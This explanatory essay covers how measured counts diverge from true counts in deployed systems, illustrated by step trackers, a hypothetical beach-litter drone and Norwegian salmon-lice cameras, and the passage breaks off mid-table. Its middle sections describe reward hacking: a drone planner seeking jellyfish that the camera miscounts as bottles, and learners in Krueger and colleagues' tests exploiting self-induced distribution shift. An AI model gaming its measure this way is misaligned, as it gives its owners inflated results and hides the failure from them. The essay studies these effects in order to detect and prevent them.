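# Counts as objectives in deployed AI systems, and how the measured count departs from the quantity that was wanted

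## How a measured count can depart from the true count

A counted objective is a goal to raise or lower the number of something. Many deployed AI systems work towards one. Video platforms try to raise views, operators of sorting robots try to lower missed picks, and companies that build coding agents compare them by how many programming tasks they solve. In each case, a detector determines what counts. It may be a camera model, a rule for logging clicks, a suite of software tests or a language model acting as judge. The measured count is the number the detector reports, and the true count is the number a careful check of every case would give. The policy is the rule or trained model that chooses the system's actions, and its owners judge it by the measured count.

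The measured count can differ from the true count for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix another. All of them occur in step counting. Many people try to walk 10,000 steps a day. *The Challenge of Measuring Exercise* (Corso and Peikon, 2025) traces this figure to a pedometer that the Japanese company Yamasa launched around 1965 under a name meaning "10,000 steps meter". The detector is a motion sensor in a watch or phone, with software that checks for the rhythm of walking. An observer with a hand tally can find the true count.

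### Four causes of a gap

Detector error is the gap between the measured count and the true count under the conditions the detector was built for. It consists of false positives, which are things wrongly counted, and false negatives, which are things missed. Huawei's *Why your step count may be higher than expected?*, a help page for its watches and phones, lists the bumps and vibrations of vehicles among the causes of false steps. Hogue, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers*, reviewed 47 studies and found that step errors were up to 25% before 2017 but now commonly fall below 5% in steady walking.

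Distribution shift is a change in conditions, not caused by the policy, that changes how often the detector errs. Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026), in *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, had 42 adults aged 51 to 80 walk for six minutes at a time wearing an Apple Watch while a physiotherapist counted their steps. When they walked unaided, the watch recorded an average of 634 steps, compared with a true count of 622. When they pushed a rolling walker, it recorded 398 steps instead of 626, an undercount of 36.4%. Jaworski, Makowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Assistive Devices on the Accuracy of Fitbits*, saw the same pattern in eleven young adults and suggested that the wrist stays too still on the frame for the sensor to register a step. In the study by Özel and colleagues, a counter worn at the waist was more accurate than the watch with the walker, overcounting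 by 4.3%, but less accurate on a very slow treadmill, where it missed 44.8% of steps and the watch missed 16.3%.

Policy influence is a gap that arises because the policy, or people responding to it, change the detector's input or how the detector classifies it. The Chinese app WeChat ranks friends by their daily steps, and Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap* describes machines that swing a phone to imitate walking. Sellers promised 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour, and one leading vendor made over 25,000 sales in 30 days. Some buyers were students. Guangdong University of Foreign Studies had announced it would require at least 10,000 steps a day on the app, and one student there said she and her roommates had tried shaking their phones by hand. The target gave people a reason to feed false steps to sensors that worked as well as before.

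A definition gap remains when a count is correct but measures something other than what was wanted. Corso and Peikon, who work for a sensor company, point out that step counts typically miss heavy lifting and high-intensity interval training, and that a stroll and a brisk walk can produce the same count but very different benefits. Health also does not improve evenly as steps increase. The Finnish guideline body Käypä hoito, summarising the review *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (2025), reports that the improvement beyond 7,000 steps a day was small.

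### The arithmetic of a count

Suppose that a drone searches a beach for plastic bottles and a camera model counts them. Let N be the number of real targets in view, in this case bottles, and M the number of non-targets, such as stones, shells and driftwood. Let s be the share of targets that the detector finds and f the share of non-targets that it wrongly counts. Then:

expected measured count = s·N + f·M

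With N = 100, M = 900, s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the camera finds 90 bottles and adds 18 false ones, for a count of 108. The count is only 8% too high, although the camera has made 28 mistakes, because the 10 misses offset 10 of the 18 false positives. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example in which an imperfect classifier reports exactly the right number of positives, 1,000, because its mistakes cancel. Nothing ensures that the two kinds of mistake will cancel, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the detector works.

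Epidemiologists use the same formula for screening tests, with shares of a population in place of counts. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* writes it in terms of sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f). In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave an adjustment that inverts the formula to recover the true figure. The mathematics also applies outside medicine, and Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, take "test" to mean any way of classifying individuals.

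Even with s and f fixed, the gap depends on the mix of targets and non-targets. Habibzadeh and colleagues give the example of an imaginary test with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 90%. It is positive for 38% of people when 33% are ill, and for about 27% when 20% are ill. Similarly, if a clean-up removes half the bottles on the beach, the count falls from 108 to 63, a drop of 42% where the real drop is 50%. If it removes all of them, the camera still reports 18, so a team told to bring the count to zero could not do it by picking up bottles.

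Rare targets are especially easy to overcount because so many other things can be mistaken for them. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulated a panel of tests for different strains of a bacterium, each with a specificity of 99.75% and a sensitivity of 80%. Most strains still appeared more common than they were. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) concludes that simply counting a classifier's positives is unreliable when the share of real positives differs at least moderately from that in the training data.

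Some detectors can also count one thing several times, which calls for a separate term:

expected measured count = s·N + f·M + R

R is the expected number of repeat counts. If the drone crosses its own path and counts a tenth of its 108 objects again, R is about 11 and the total about 119. The screening formula has no such term, since each person contributes one result. An inspector who checks the photographs one by one may overlook repeats, because each photograph can show a real bottle. A more sensitive camera can increase R, because it recognises the same bottle more reliably on the second pass.

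If low sun puts glare on the sand and lowers s to 0.6, the count falls to 78 although all 100 bottles are still there. In the original light, a drone route planner whose owners reward it for a high count might extend the flight over 2,000 more stones and shells, which adds 40 false positives and brings the count to 148. Or it might find 200 stranded jellyfish, which the camera mistakes for bottles half the time, adding about 100 false positives.

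| Situation | Bottles in view | Other objects in view | Expected count | Share of counted objects that are bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flight | 100 | 900 | 108 | 83% |
| Low sun (s = 0.6) | 100 | 900 | 78 | 77% |
| 2,000 more ordinary objects | 100 | 2,900 | 148 | 61% |
| 200 jellyfish | 100 | 1,100 | 208 | 43% |

In the formula, each additional bottle in view adds 0.9 to the expected count, each jellyfish 0.5, and each stone 0.02. Two jellyfish add slightly more than one bottle, so a planner that maximises the count will go after jellyfish if they are easier to find. It takes 50 stones to raise the expected count by one, so stones are worth seeking only where reaching them takes almost no effort.

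A test of the camera before deployment could easily have missed this weakness, because f is an average over everything that is not a bottle. Suppose the original 900 objects included 20 jellyfish. The camera would mistake half of them for bottles, producing 10 of the 18 false positives, and the other 880 objects would produce 8. The average of 0.02 would be correct, but it would not predict the error rate when a planner seeks out the objects the camera most often mistakes for bottles.

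Reward hacking is the usual name for earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) places the fault in the evaluator and treats the pressure a system puts on it as a separate quantity. The beach example fits this division. The camera confused jellyfish with bottles all along, but the confusion did little harm until a planner could score higher because of it.

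### Goodhart's law, auto-induced shift and performative prediction

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect.

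The regressional variant arises from noise alone. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scores also selects for large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. On the beach, if the camera's mistakes are independent of one another, the count from a single flight has a standard deviation of about 5. If the owner tries fifty equally good routes, the highest count will be about 120, with the same 100 bottles in view. The owner should expect a count of about 108 from the next flight. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since a statistician can discount the winning score, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Both are right, because the discount corrects the forecast but doesn't remove the noise that obscured which route was best.

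In the extremal variant, selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. In the causal variant, an intervention itself breaks the relation, as when a dense cluster of windmills alters the wind its builders relied on, or a teacher changes the grades. The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. In a story about colonial India that may be legend, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Even a perfect count of dead cobras would not have measured what the authorities wanted, which was fewer live ones, and the reward widened this definition gap.

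Manheim and Garrabrant define Goodhart effects as requiring optimisation. The steps the watch missed with the rolling walker are therefore not a Goodhart effect, because nobody was selecting for anything. Extremal effects count as policy influence because the policy's own selection causes them, though they can look like distribution shift.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Further optimisation becomes useless in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the favourable case, in which optimisation stays useful because extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. Step rankings probably fail that condition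 at the top, because walkers tire but a machine that adds 6,000 steps an hour can run all night. Sixth Tone spoke to a man in Xi'an who spent a whole Saturday on his feet, found a colleague nearly 40,000 steps ahead of him, and concluded that the colleague had bought a gadget.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. When a crash-prediction model trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the shift is an ordinary one, because the model didn't cause the snow. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict, and only the second is an auto-induced shift. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a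 collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020, and it gives this feedback a mathematical form. As *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets it out, a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of cases D(θ), and its performative risk is its average loss on those cases:

Risk(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

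A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. A stable model can have a higher risk than an optimal one, so engineers who retrain until nothing changes may settle on an inferior model. For a counted objective, s, f, N and M can all depend on the policy, so values of s and f measured under an old policy may be wrong for a new one.

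*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions that performative prediction is more than a restatement of Goodhart's law. In one of its examples, a forecast of the fastest route becomes false because many drivers follow it and jam the road, though no one is gaming a measure. The literatures on performative prediction and Goodhart's law also both use "distribution shift" for changes that a model causes. Reserving the term for outside changes distinguishes glare on the sand from the effects of a planner that looks for jellyfish.

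### Telling the causes apart

A single count is not enough to determine its cause. A count of 78 is equally consistent with 100 bottles in low sun and with a beach in normal light that has lost a third of its bottles. A count of 148 might come from 2,000 extra stones or from a better planner that has brought 144 bottles into view.

Measuring detector error requires taking a random sample of objects under the original conditions and checking each by hand. The sample must include objects the detector ignored, because checking only its positives would not reveal any misses. It must also be large enough to estimate f precisely. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe an antibody survey in Andorra that used a test validated on 48 people with the disease and 48 without. The test's estimated specificity was 100%, with a confidence interval from 95% to 100%. For the drone, the same uncertainty about f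 could mean anywhere from 0 to 45 false bottles among 900 objects.

Distribution shift shows up when the policy stays fixed and the conditions change. The step study by Özel and colleagues comes close to testing this, because the same people did the same walk with the same watch, with and without walking aids, in random order. They also wore a soft knee brace whenever they used an aid. The brace alone cannot explain the undercount with the rolling walker, because the watch's average was only 0.1% off when they wore the brace and pushed an oxygen trolley. The drone's owners could run a similar test by flying the same route over the same bottles at noon and at dusk. If s is lower at dusk, the light is the likely reason.

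To test for policy influence, the owners instead keep conditions fixed, run two policies, and check each by hand. The hand check should be a held-out measurement, one that the owners neither train the policy on nor show to it, because the policy could otherwise learn to satisfy the check as well. Where light and route planner may both matter, the owners can separate their effects by flying each planner in each kind of light.

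Krueger and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to find out which learning methods exploit their own influence. In one of their small tests, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so predicting zero for each is best if the learner ignores its influence on them. But predicting above 0.5 for one quantity reduces the spread of the other at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. Ordinary training did not lead learners to exploit this effect. Adding population-based training, an outer loop that periodically replaces the worst of several learners with copies of the best, could lead them to exploit it heavily, even though the loss function was the same. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier actions, removed the problem in the small tests. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, which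 is a reason to repeat such comparisons in a setting close to the real one.

Recounting cannot reveal a definition gap. One way to look for it is to ask the people who set the goal whether the count from a perfect detector, with s = 1, f = 0 and no repeats, would have satisfied them. On the beach, that detector would report 100 bottles. If the town wanted to know how much plastic was lying there, this count would leave out other items, such as a lost fishing net that might weigh more than all the bottles together.

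## Sea lice on Norwegian salmon farms

Salmon lice are small marine crustaceans that attach to salmon and eat their blood, mucus and skin cells, as Nautilus' *Watch Norway’s Lice-Zapping Robots Protect Salmon Farms* (2026) explains. Norwegian farmers raise salmon in net cages in the sea, and lice that breed on the farmed fish spread to wild ones. The share of wild Atlantic salmon that return to Norwegian rivers has almost halved since the 1970s. *The environmental effectiveness of sea lice regulation* (2020) describes lice as an important part of the explanation. Norway has responded with increasingly strict limits on the average number of lice per farmed fish.

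The limits apply mainly to adult female lice. Farms must keep the average at or below 0.5 adult females per fish, or 0.2 from week 16 to the end of week 21, roughly mid-April to late May. A farm that exceeds the limit must delouse its fish, which is hard on the salmon. *Status automatisk lusetelling* (Djupevåg and Rokkones, 2025), a presentation by staff of the Norwegian Food Safety Authority, Mattilsynet, explains that farmers' counts also feed the models behind the "traffic light" system. This system gives each production area along the coast a colour that governs how much the industry may grow there. A low count can therefore spare a farm a treatment and later help its whole area to expand.

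### Counting by hand

Farm staff normally count lice by hand every week, on at least 10 or 20 fish per cage depending on the season. They attract the fish with feed, crowd them in a net, lift them into a tank of anaesthetic and inspect them one at a time. They sort the lice into sessile lice (young and fixed in place), mobile lice (including adult males) and adult females. The most detailed study of this method is Bui, Folkedal and colleagues' *Standardisation of manual louse counts for validation of automatic camera systems*, the final report of a 2023–2024 project led by Norway's Institute of Marine Research.

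Some lice fall off before anyone can count them. Bui and colleagues cite preliminary data in which between 2% and 38% of lice came off while a net crowded the fish. The average loss over four trials was 8% for adult females and 20% for the youngest mobile lice. Others fall off in the anaesthetic, where the project measured losses from 10% for sessile lice to 29% for small mobile ones. Staff can recover these by sieving the anaesthetic water, but they can't recover the lice that fell off in the sea.

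Staff also overlook lice that are still on the fish. In the project, technicians inspected each fish in the air for under 30 seconds, as farm staff commonly do, and then counted again with the fish underwater in a shallow tub. At the first of two sites, the underwater count found 5.6 times as many sessile lice and 1.27 times as many mobile lice, but hardly any more adult females. *Referansemetode for manuell lusetelling (AutoSOP)*, a set of instructions also from Havforskningsinstituttet, reports that an experienced counter working in air finds half of the small mobile lice, about 75% of the large ones and 93% of adult females.

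Counting every louse on 20 fish would still give an imprecise average for the cage, because some fish carry many more lice than others. At the project's commercial farm, the standard error with 20 fish was 27.0% of the mean. If that figure held in a cage with a true average of 0.5 lice per fish, about 95% of samples would average between 0.24 and 0.76. In the project's small research cages, the error was 16.6%. The error grows when lice are scarce, as they are near the limits. *Telling av lakselus* (Helgesen and Kristoffersen, 2018) therefore warned against basing a judgement on a single count.

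Farms report one average for the whole site, which reduces the sampling error. Averaging eight similar cages would cut it from 27% to about 10%. Averaging would not correct for lice that fall off or escape notice, because those losses lower the count in every cage. It also would not correct for differences in method between farms. *Practices to obtain lice counts at Norwegian salmon farms* (Thorvaldsen, Frank and Sunde, 2019) found that farms used different equipment and crowded the fish for different lengths of time, and that staff had trouble telling species and stages apart.

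The institute's standardised count is meant to come closer to the true number of lice. Trained counters hold the fish under water, use a headlamp, pick off the mobile lice with tweezers, lay them on white paper to avoid counting any twice, and sieve the anaesthetic for loose lice. They spend about 60 seconds on each fish. *Standard operasjonsprosedyre for manuell lusetelling til validering av automatisk telling* (Bui, Folkedal and colleagues, 2024), the procedure that came out of the project, states that standardised counts are often twice as high as ordinary farm counts. Counting in air can explain little of that difference for adult females, since an experienced counter misses only 7% of them that way. Less training, poorer light, unsieved anaesthetic and motives for counting low may explain the rest.

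### How the OptoScale camera counts

Several companies now sell cameras that count lice on fish as they swim. The project tested the Bioscope, made by the Norwegian company OptoScale. It hangs in the cage at the depth where most of the fish are and combines a pair of cameras for measuring distance, a high-resolution colour camera and two lamps. Its software turns images into a daily average in these steps:

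1. An object-detection model finds each fish in the image and crops the picture around it.
2. The paired cameras measure the distance to the fish, and the software keeps only fish within the range where the image is in focus.
3. The software rejects images of poor quality.
4. A second detection model marks the position and size of each louse and sorts it into one of three classes: adult female salmon lice, mobile salmon lice and *Caligus elongatus*, another species of louse.
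5. The software traces the outline of the fish and discards any louse outside it, on the assumption that it sits on a different fish.
6. It counts a louse that lies wholly inside the outline twice, to allow for the side facing away from the camera. It counts a louse on the outline once, because a camera on the other side might also detect it.

The doubling in the last step is wrong for most individual fish but can be right on average. Suppose a salmon has L lice on its left side, R on its right side and E along the edge. A picture of the left side gives 2L + E, and a picture of the right gives 2R + E. The average is L + R + E, which is the correct total. Bui and colleagues justify the doubling by assuming that lice spread evenly over both sides, but it also works with an uneven spread if the camera photographs both sides equally often. Caged salmon tend to circle in a ring-shaped school,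 so they could keep turning the same side to a fixed camera, and the count would then depend on an even spread.

Unlike the manual count, a camera photographs the fish before a net can knock any lice off, and it samples far more than 20 of them. But current systems cannot reliably identify sessile lice, which are too small, and they can confuse *Caligus* with mobile salmon lice. Neither problem directly affects the count of adult females, on which the limits depend.

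### A detector that failed in murky water

The researchers tested the cameras at two sites in Austevoll, on Norway's west coast. From August to November 2023 they used four research cages, each 12 metres square with about 3,000 salmon, and made standardised counts of 100 fish. They then moved to four full-size cages at a commercial farm, where the cameras ran from December 2023 until late summer 2024 and the standardised counts covered 60 fish, later about 30. Over both trials the average varied from 0 to 7 adult female lice per fish, and the farms deloused several times.

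OptoScale supplied two versions of the louse detector, one for clear water and one for poor visibility. The researchers measured visibility by lowering a Secchi disc into the sea until they could no longer see it. When visibility at the research cages was below six metres, the clear-water version found only about one mobile louse in five. The low-visibility version matched the standardised counts of salmon lice throughout. At the commercial farm, both versions did well in winter, when visibility was over 12 metres, but the clear-water version began to undercount in spring as algae clouded the sea.

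This is a clear case of distribution shift. The algae changed the images, and one detector found a much smaller share of the lice, although the lice were still there. The step that rejects poor images did not prevent this. The algae also bloom in the same season that the limit drops to 0.2. If a detector missed adult females at the rate this one missed mobile lice, a cage with 1.0 per fish would appear to have exactly 0.2, and the farm would not treat it.

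Validation only in winter would have passed the clear-water version. The institute's procedure therefore requires tests in spring and summer, by day and by night, at different levels of infestation and preferably both before and after a delousing. One suggested design is to count 30 fish in each of four cages every second week for six months, or 1,560 fish in total. The procedure also forbids the developer to train or adjust the detector on images from the validation period, so that the manual count remains a held-out check. The camera's measure of image quality could also give some warning, since it fell and rose with the Secchi readings at the research cages.

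### What the correlations show

For the low-visibility version, the researchers compared camera and manual counts from all the cages. For adult females, the camera counts had a correlation of 0.981 with the standardised counts and 0.686 with the farms' weekly counts. For mobile lice, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.756. The table gives the fitted lines for adult females, and its last three columns apply those lines to possible manual counts.

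| Manual count compared with the camera | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Camera reading at a manual count of 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 0.981 | 0.737 | 0.132 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Farm | 0.686 | 1.377 | 0.123 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 2.88 |

A camera can correlate perfectly with the true count and still be wrong about the number of lice, as it would if it found exactly half of them in every cage. The slope of 0.737 means that the camera's reading rises by only about three quarters of a louse for each additional louse in the standardised count. Bui and colleagues suggest that the detector cannot separate lice that cluster together on heavily infested fish. At low levels, the camera tends to read higher than the standardised count, perhaps because it includes lice that would have fallen off during capture, in which case its reading is the more accurate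 of the two.

The wide range of the data also raises the correlation. Cages are easier to rank correctly when some have no lice and others have seven adult females per fish than when all of them lie between 0.2 and 0.5, the range where treatment decisions are made. When the researchers split a manually counted sample into two groups of 30 fish, the two averages had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.99 where lice were plentiful, but only 0.82 for adult females at the commercial farm, where they were scarcer. Bui and colleagues propose that a correlation above 0.80 between camera and standardised count should be achievable and can serve as a simple proxy in validation, but a regulator who relied on it alone could approve a camera that undercounts by half.

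One of the study's four authors, Ingar Stian Nerbø, is an OptoScale employee, and the company supplied all the automated counts. The report does document how badly one of OptoScale's detectors failed, but the good results for the other come from one manufacturer's camera at two sites in a single municipality.

### Calibrating to a biased count

When the project began, Mattilsynet had already allowed some farms to report camera counts instead of manual ones, in each case because the two agreed closely in the same cages. Bui and colleagues object that manual counts underestimate lice, so cameras tuned to agree with them probably will too.

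Suppose a cage has 1.0 adult female louse per fish, and the camera finds 0.9 while farm staff find 0.5. An engineer who wants the camera to match the staff will multiply its output by 0.56, so that it reports 0.5. The error is now harder to notice, because the camera repeats it every day across a great many fish and each new manual count seems to confirm it. At a neighbouring farm with equally many lice but more careful staff, who find 0.8, the same camera would get a factor of 0.89, so the two cages would have official counts of 0.5 and 0.8 despite having the same number of lice per fish. Methods that statistically correct a detector using a hand-labelled sample have the same weakness if the labels are biased.

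One of Mattilsynet's conditions in 2024, listed by Djupevåg and Rokkones, was that the system display both the lice level it recorded and the level after calibration. An inspector can then tell how much of the official number comes from the adjustment.

*Fallacy of a correction factor in automated computer vision-based lice counting*, a master's thesis from the University of Bergen, shows how confusing a poor reference can be. It used human-verified lice counts from Stingray Marine Solutions, another Norwegian company, whose images usually show only part of each fish. The aim was to find a factor that would correct for lice on the hidden side. This factor should have been above 1, and near 2 if the camera found every louse on the side it photographed. But when the thesis fitted statistical models to predict the manual counts that farms had reported to the authorities, the camera counts had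 to be scaled down to match.

Images of one side of a salmon miss the lice on the other side, so the explanation must lie in the comparison with manual counts. The manual counts may have been very low. If the images show at most half of the lice and the farms reported fewer than the images show, the farms reported less than half of the true number. That fits the institute's observation that standardised counts are often double the farms' own.

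The explanation may also be statistical. The thesis compared samples of similar size, and the average from a small sample of images is quite noisy. Noise in a regression's predictor pulls the slope towards zero. If noise caused half of the variation in the camera counts, a true factor of 2 would appear as 1, and with more noise it would fall below 1. The thesis examined both statistical and procedural explanations with simulated counts. Whatever the mix of causes, its factor converts camera counts into the counts farms report and cannot be used to estimate how many lice are on the hidden side. The OptoScale trial is a better test of that because it compared doubled counts with a more careful reference and found them about equal near 0.5.

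### Reasons to count low

Bui and colleagues report that some farmers are afraid to install cameras because they would count more lice and would have to treat sooner. The fitted line for farm counts suggests the fear is realistic. On average, the camera would already read 0.5 when the farm's own count was only about 0.27, although individual counts varied widely around the line. Mattilsynet (2026), in a report on direct reporting from cameras, records a related worry that a farm that switches early could be treated more strictly than a neighbour that still counts by hand, even if both have the same number of lice.

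The regulator, Mattilsynet, has also acknowledged that people may deliberately skew the manual count. Its undated presentation *Tenke nytt om lus* lists "incentives for strategic counting" among the problems of the manual method and calls the resulting numbers a fragile basis for regulation.

The best evidence that this happens comes from the reported numbers. In *Targets and measures*, Jeong, Arriagada and Revie (2023) tested Goodhart's law on public data from Norway and British Columbia, Canada. In Norway they found unexpected, sharp drops in the number of adult female lice reported around the limits of 0.5 and 0.2. The pattern was much clearer in the south of the country and in the most recent years. In British Columbia, where the limit is three mobile lice per fish, they found little sign of such drops.

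Drops of this kind can occur without misreporting if farms delouse when they come close to the limit, because the true number of lice then falls too. But the study also found that females made up only about 20% of the adult salmon lice reported in Norway, compared with about 43% in British Columbia. If the real proportion were 43% in both places, the share of adult females that Norwegian farms reported would range from about a third, if the rest went unrecorded, to nearly half, if staff recorded the rest as males.

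Careless counting should have raised the share of adult females, because they are the largest lice and the easiest to find. Treatment does not readily explain the low share either, unless it kills females more easily than males. Recording some females in a category that the limit does not cover would explain it, and such choices would be easy to excuse because the stages are hard to tell apart. The data cannot show who made these choices or why, and the two countries may differ in other ways. Even so, the study gives good reason to think that the limit itself has distorted the count, which would make this a case of policy influence as well as detector error.

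The Canadian counts may also be inaccurate. Simon Fraser University's *Study suggests sea lice on salmon is under-reported at B.C. salmon farms* (2020) describes research that found striking evidence of under-reporting in British Columbia, where high counts also oblige farms to carry out costly treatments. Farms can undercount at every level without creating a visible break at the limit, so smooth data do not prove that the counts are right.

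Cameras remove some of these opportunities but not all. A farm that had daily camera counts but had to report only one day a week could choose the lowest. If the daily counts varied at random around a steady level with a standard deviation of 10%, the lowest of seven would be about 14% below that level on average. Mattilsynet (2026) gives this danger as a reason for collecting a figure every day.

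### A laser that depends on the same detector

Stingray's system kills lice as well as counting them. According to the Bergen thesis, it detects lice on swimming fish by machine vision and destroys them with a laser. If the farm also uses the system's images to report its lice numbers, the same detector determines what the laser fires at and what is counted.

This arrangement could hide a failure, although this is an inference from the design and nobody has shown it happening. Suppose a cage has 1.0 adult female louse per fish, and the detector can recognise 80% of the lice but always misses the other 20%, perhaps because they are unusually pale or sit behind a fin. The count starts at 0.80. If the laser kills nine tenths of the lice that the detector can recognise, the count falls by 90% to 0.08, well under the spring limit, but the true number falls by only 72% to 0.28, which is over the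 limit.

The harm depends on the detector missing the same lice every time. If it missed lice at random, it would find most of them on a later pass, and no hidden group would build up. If it kept missing the same ones, those lice would be the ones that survive and breed. If the trait that hides them is hereditary, the lice in the cage would become harder to detect over the generations, and the detector would become less accurate without any change to its software.

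People who check the images can catch false alarms and lice that the software overlooked, but not lice that the camera never photographed. A standardised manual count from the same cage would reveal the whole gap, and a second company's camera might too, if it did not have the same blind spots. Mattilsynet (2026) lists as an open question how to calculate the official number when a cage has cameras from more than one supplier. Averaging the cameras' counts would discard useful evidence, because a widening difference between them is one of the few signs of this problem that a farm could see without catching fish.

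### Where Norwegian regulation stands

Mattilsynet has been able to exempt farms from the manual count since 2020. According to its guidance, an exemption covers particular cages or other production units for a fixed period. Djupevåg and Rokkones report that about 30 companies received one in 2024, for seven different camera systems. They stress that Norway has not approved any automatic method and that the exemptions exist to gather knowledge. By December 2025, the regulator had found that accuracy varied widely and that some of the systems in use did not count well enough. *Slår fast* (Vandeskog, 2024), an article by a researcher at the Norwegian Computing Center, had already pointed out large discrepancies in automatic counting.

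The 2024 conditions also allowed supervised manual counts to override the camera, and required developers to take part in research initiated by the authorities. For 2025, Mattilsynet proposed keeping only the research requirement. In the longer term, it wants accredited bodies to certify counting equipment and third parties to check that the equipment continues to work. It also wants the machine to produce the count without human influence, and inspectors to be able to verify that count afterwards.

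In late 2025 Mattilsynet spent six weeks working with OptoScale and the certification company DNV to test how cameras could report to it directly. The resulting prototype, which Mattilsynet (2026) describes, accepts one set of figures per cage per day, including the average number of adult females and of mobile lice, the sea temperature, and a code that identifies the camera and the version of the counting algorithm. This code could prove important because the two OptoScale detectors gave very different numbers for the same fish. An inspector who did not know about a software update could mistake its effect for a real change in lice numbers.

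The prototype also has a field, based on the draft Norwegian standard, for uncertainty in the adult female figure. It gives the model's confidence that the figure represents the cage. This score is useful when the camera has photographed few fish, but it might not reveal a detector that is consistently wrong, because a system that misses four lice in five on thousands of fish can still produce a very stable average.

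Mattilsynet decided not to collect images and left verification of the counts to the standard and to future certification. It also allowed whoever submitted a count to correct or delete it, although it aims to be certain that nobody has changed a number after the algorithm produced it. Farmers did not want the participants to share farm data openly, so the test used old data with the names of farms and companies hidden. The test showed that the technical connection works, but not how farms would behave when the numbers have consequences.

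A committee at Standard Norge, the national standards body, drafted the standard for counting lice without handling the fish. The process includes an eight-week public consultation. By December 2025 the committee had removed validation from the text, so even a finished standard would not settle how to prove that a camera counts correctly. The committee aimed at that time to complete the standard in the first half of 2026. The February 2026 report still refers to it as a draft, and it is unclear whether the committee has since finished.

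A follow-up project called LuseMet, which began in January 2026 and is due to run until March 2027, is now examining that question. In its instructions for the project, Havforskningsinstituttet asks fish-health biologists around the country to count 30 fish per cage by the standardised method. The institute then obtains the camera's figures for the previous five days directly from the supplier, so the farm cannot select them. The project will measure how much standardised counts vary between counters, capture methods and repeated samples from the same cage, and how closely camera counts match them in different conditions. Counters also note whether lice are transparent (hard to see without a headlamp), which could help identify lice that cameras miss.

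LuseMet may provide the least evidence about lice levels just below the spring limit, where a small error can determine whether a farm has to treat. The instructions recommend counting in cages with more than about 0.2 adult females per fish, or with many other lice, so that there are enough lice to measure. This makes sense statistically, since a sample of 30 fish at the spring limit would contain only about six adult females.

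Even a more accurate count would not measure the threat to the wild fish Norway wants to protect, because the limit applies to the average number of lice per farmed fish, while the harm depends on the total number of lice in an area. If a farm doubles its stock and keeps the average at 0.2, it has twice as many lice. A 2025 government white paper raised the possibility of a quota on lice, with the goal of keeping deaths of wild fish from lice below 10%.

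The first idea was to limit the number of larvae that farms release. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Lusekvote* (2026) reports that scientists from several institutions advised in June 2026 that farms keep counting adult females instead, because this would be more predictable for farmers and probably easier to enforce. They estimated the acceptable total for wild salmon at between 0.9 and 4 million adult females at any one time, depending on the production area, and much lower levels for sea trout, which stay near the coast for longer. An area with 10 million farmed salmon and an average of 0.2 adult females per fish would have 2 million of them. To calculate such totals, the regulator would have to multiply the camera's average by the number of fish in each cage, but Mattilsynet (2026) considers the monthly fish counts it now receives too coarse for that.

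## Correcting a faulty count with a labelled sample: bird roosts, damaged buildings and passengers

The Norwegian lice cameras show how a biased reference count can spoil a correction. When the reference is sound, people can often recover the true count from a poor detector by checking a small sample of its output. Researchers have done this for roosting birds and damaged buildings, and the German transport industry uses labelled samples to decide whether a passenger counter is good enough. The problem is much easier in these cases because nobody is trying to exploit the detector's mistakes.

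### Inverting the count formula

In the beach example, the expected count was s·N + f·M. If the camera examines T objects in all, then M = T − N, and solving for the number of bottles gives:

N = (C − f·T) / (s − f)

C is the measured count. With C = 108, T = 1,000, s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the corrected count is (108 − 20) / 0.88 = 100, which is the true number. This is Rogan and Gladen's adjustment for screening tests, written with counts instead of shares. The denominator, s − f, measures how well the detector separates targets from other things. If s and f are equal, the camera flags stones as often as bottles, and no correction is possible. If they are close, the division magnifies every error in C, s and f.

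The table applies the values from the original flight, s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, to four flights over the same 100 bottles.

| Situation | Objects in view | Measured count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flight | 1,000 | 108 | 100 |
| 2,000 more ordinary objects | 3,000 | 148 | 100 |
| Low sun (true s = 0.6) | 1,000 | 78 | 66 |
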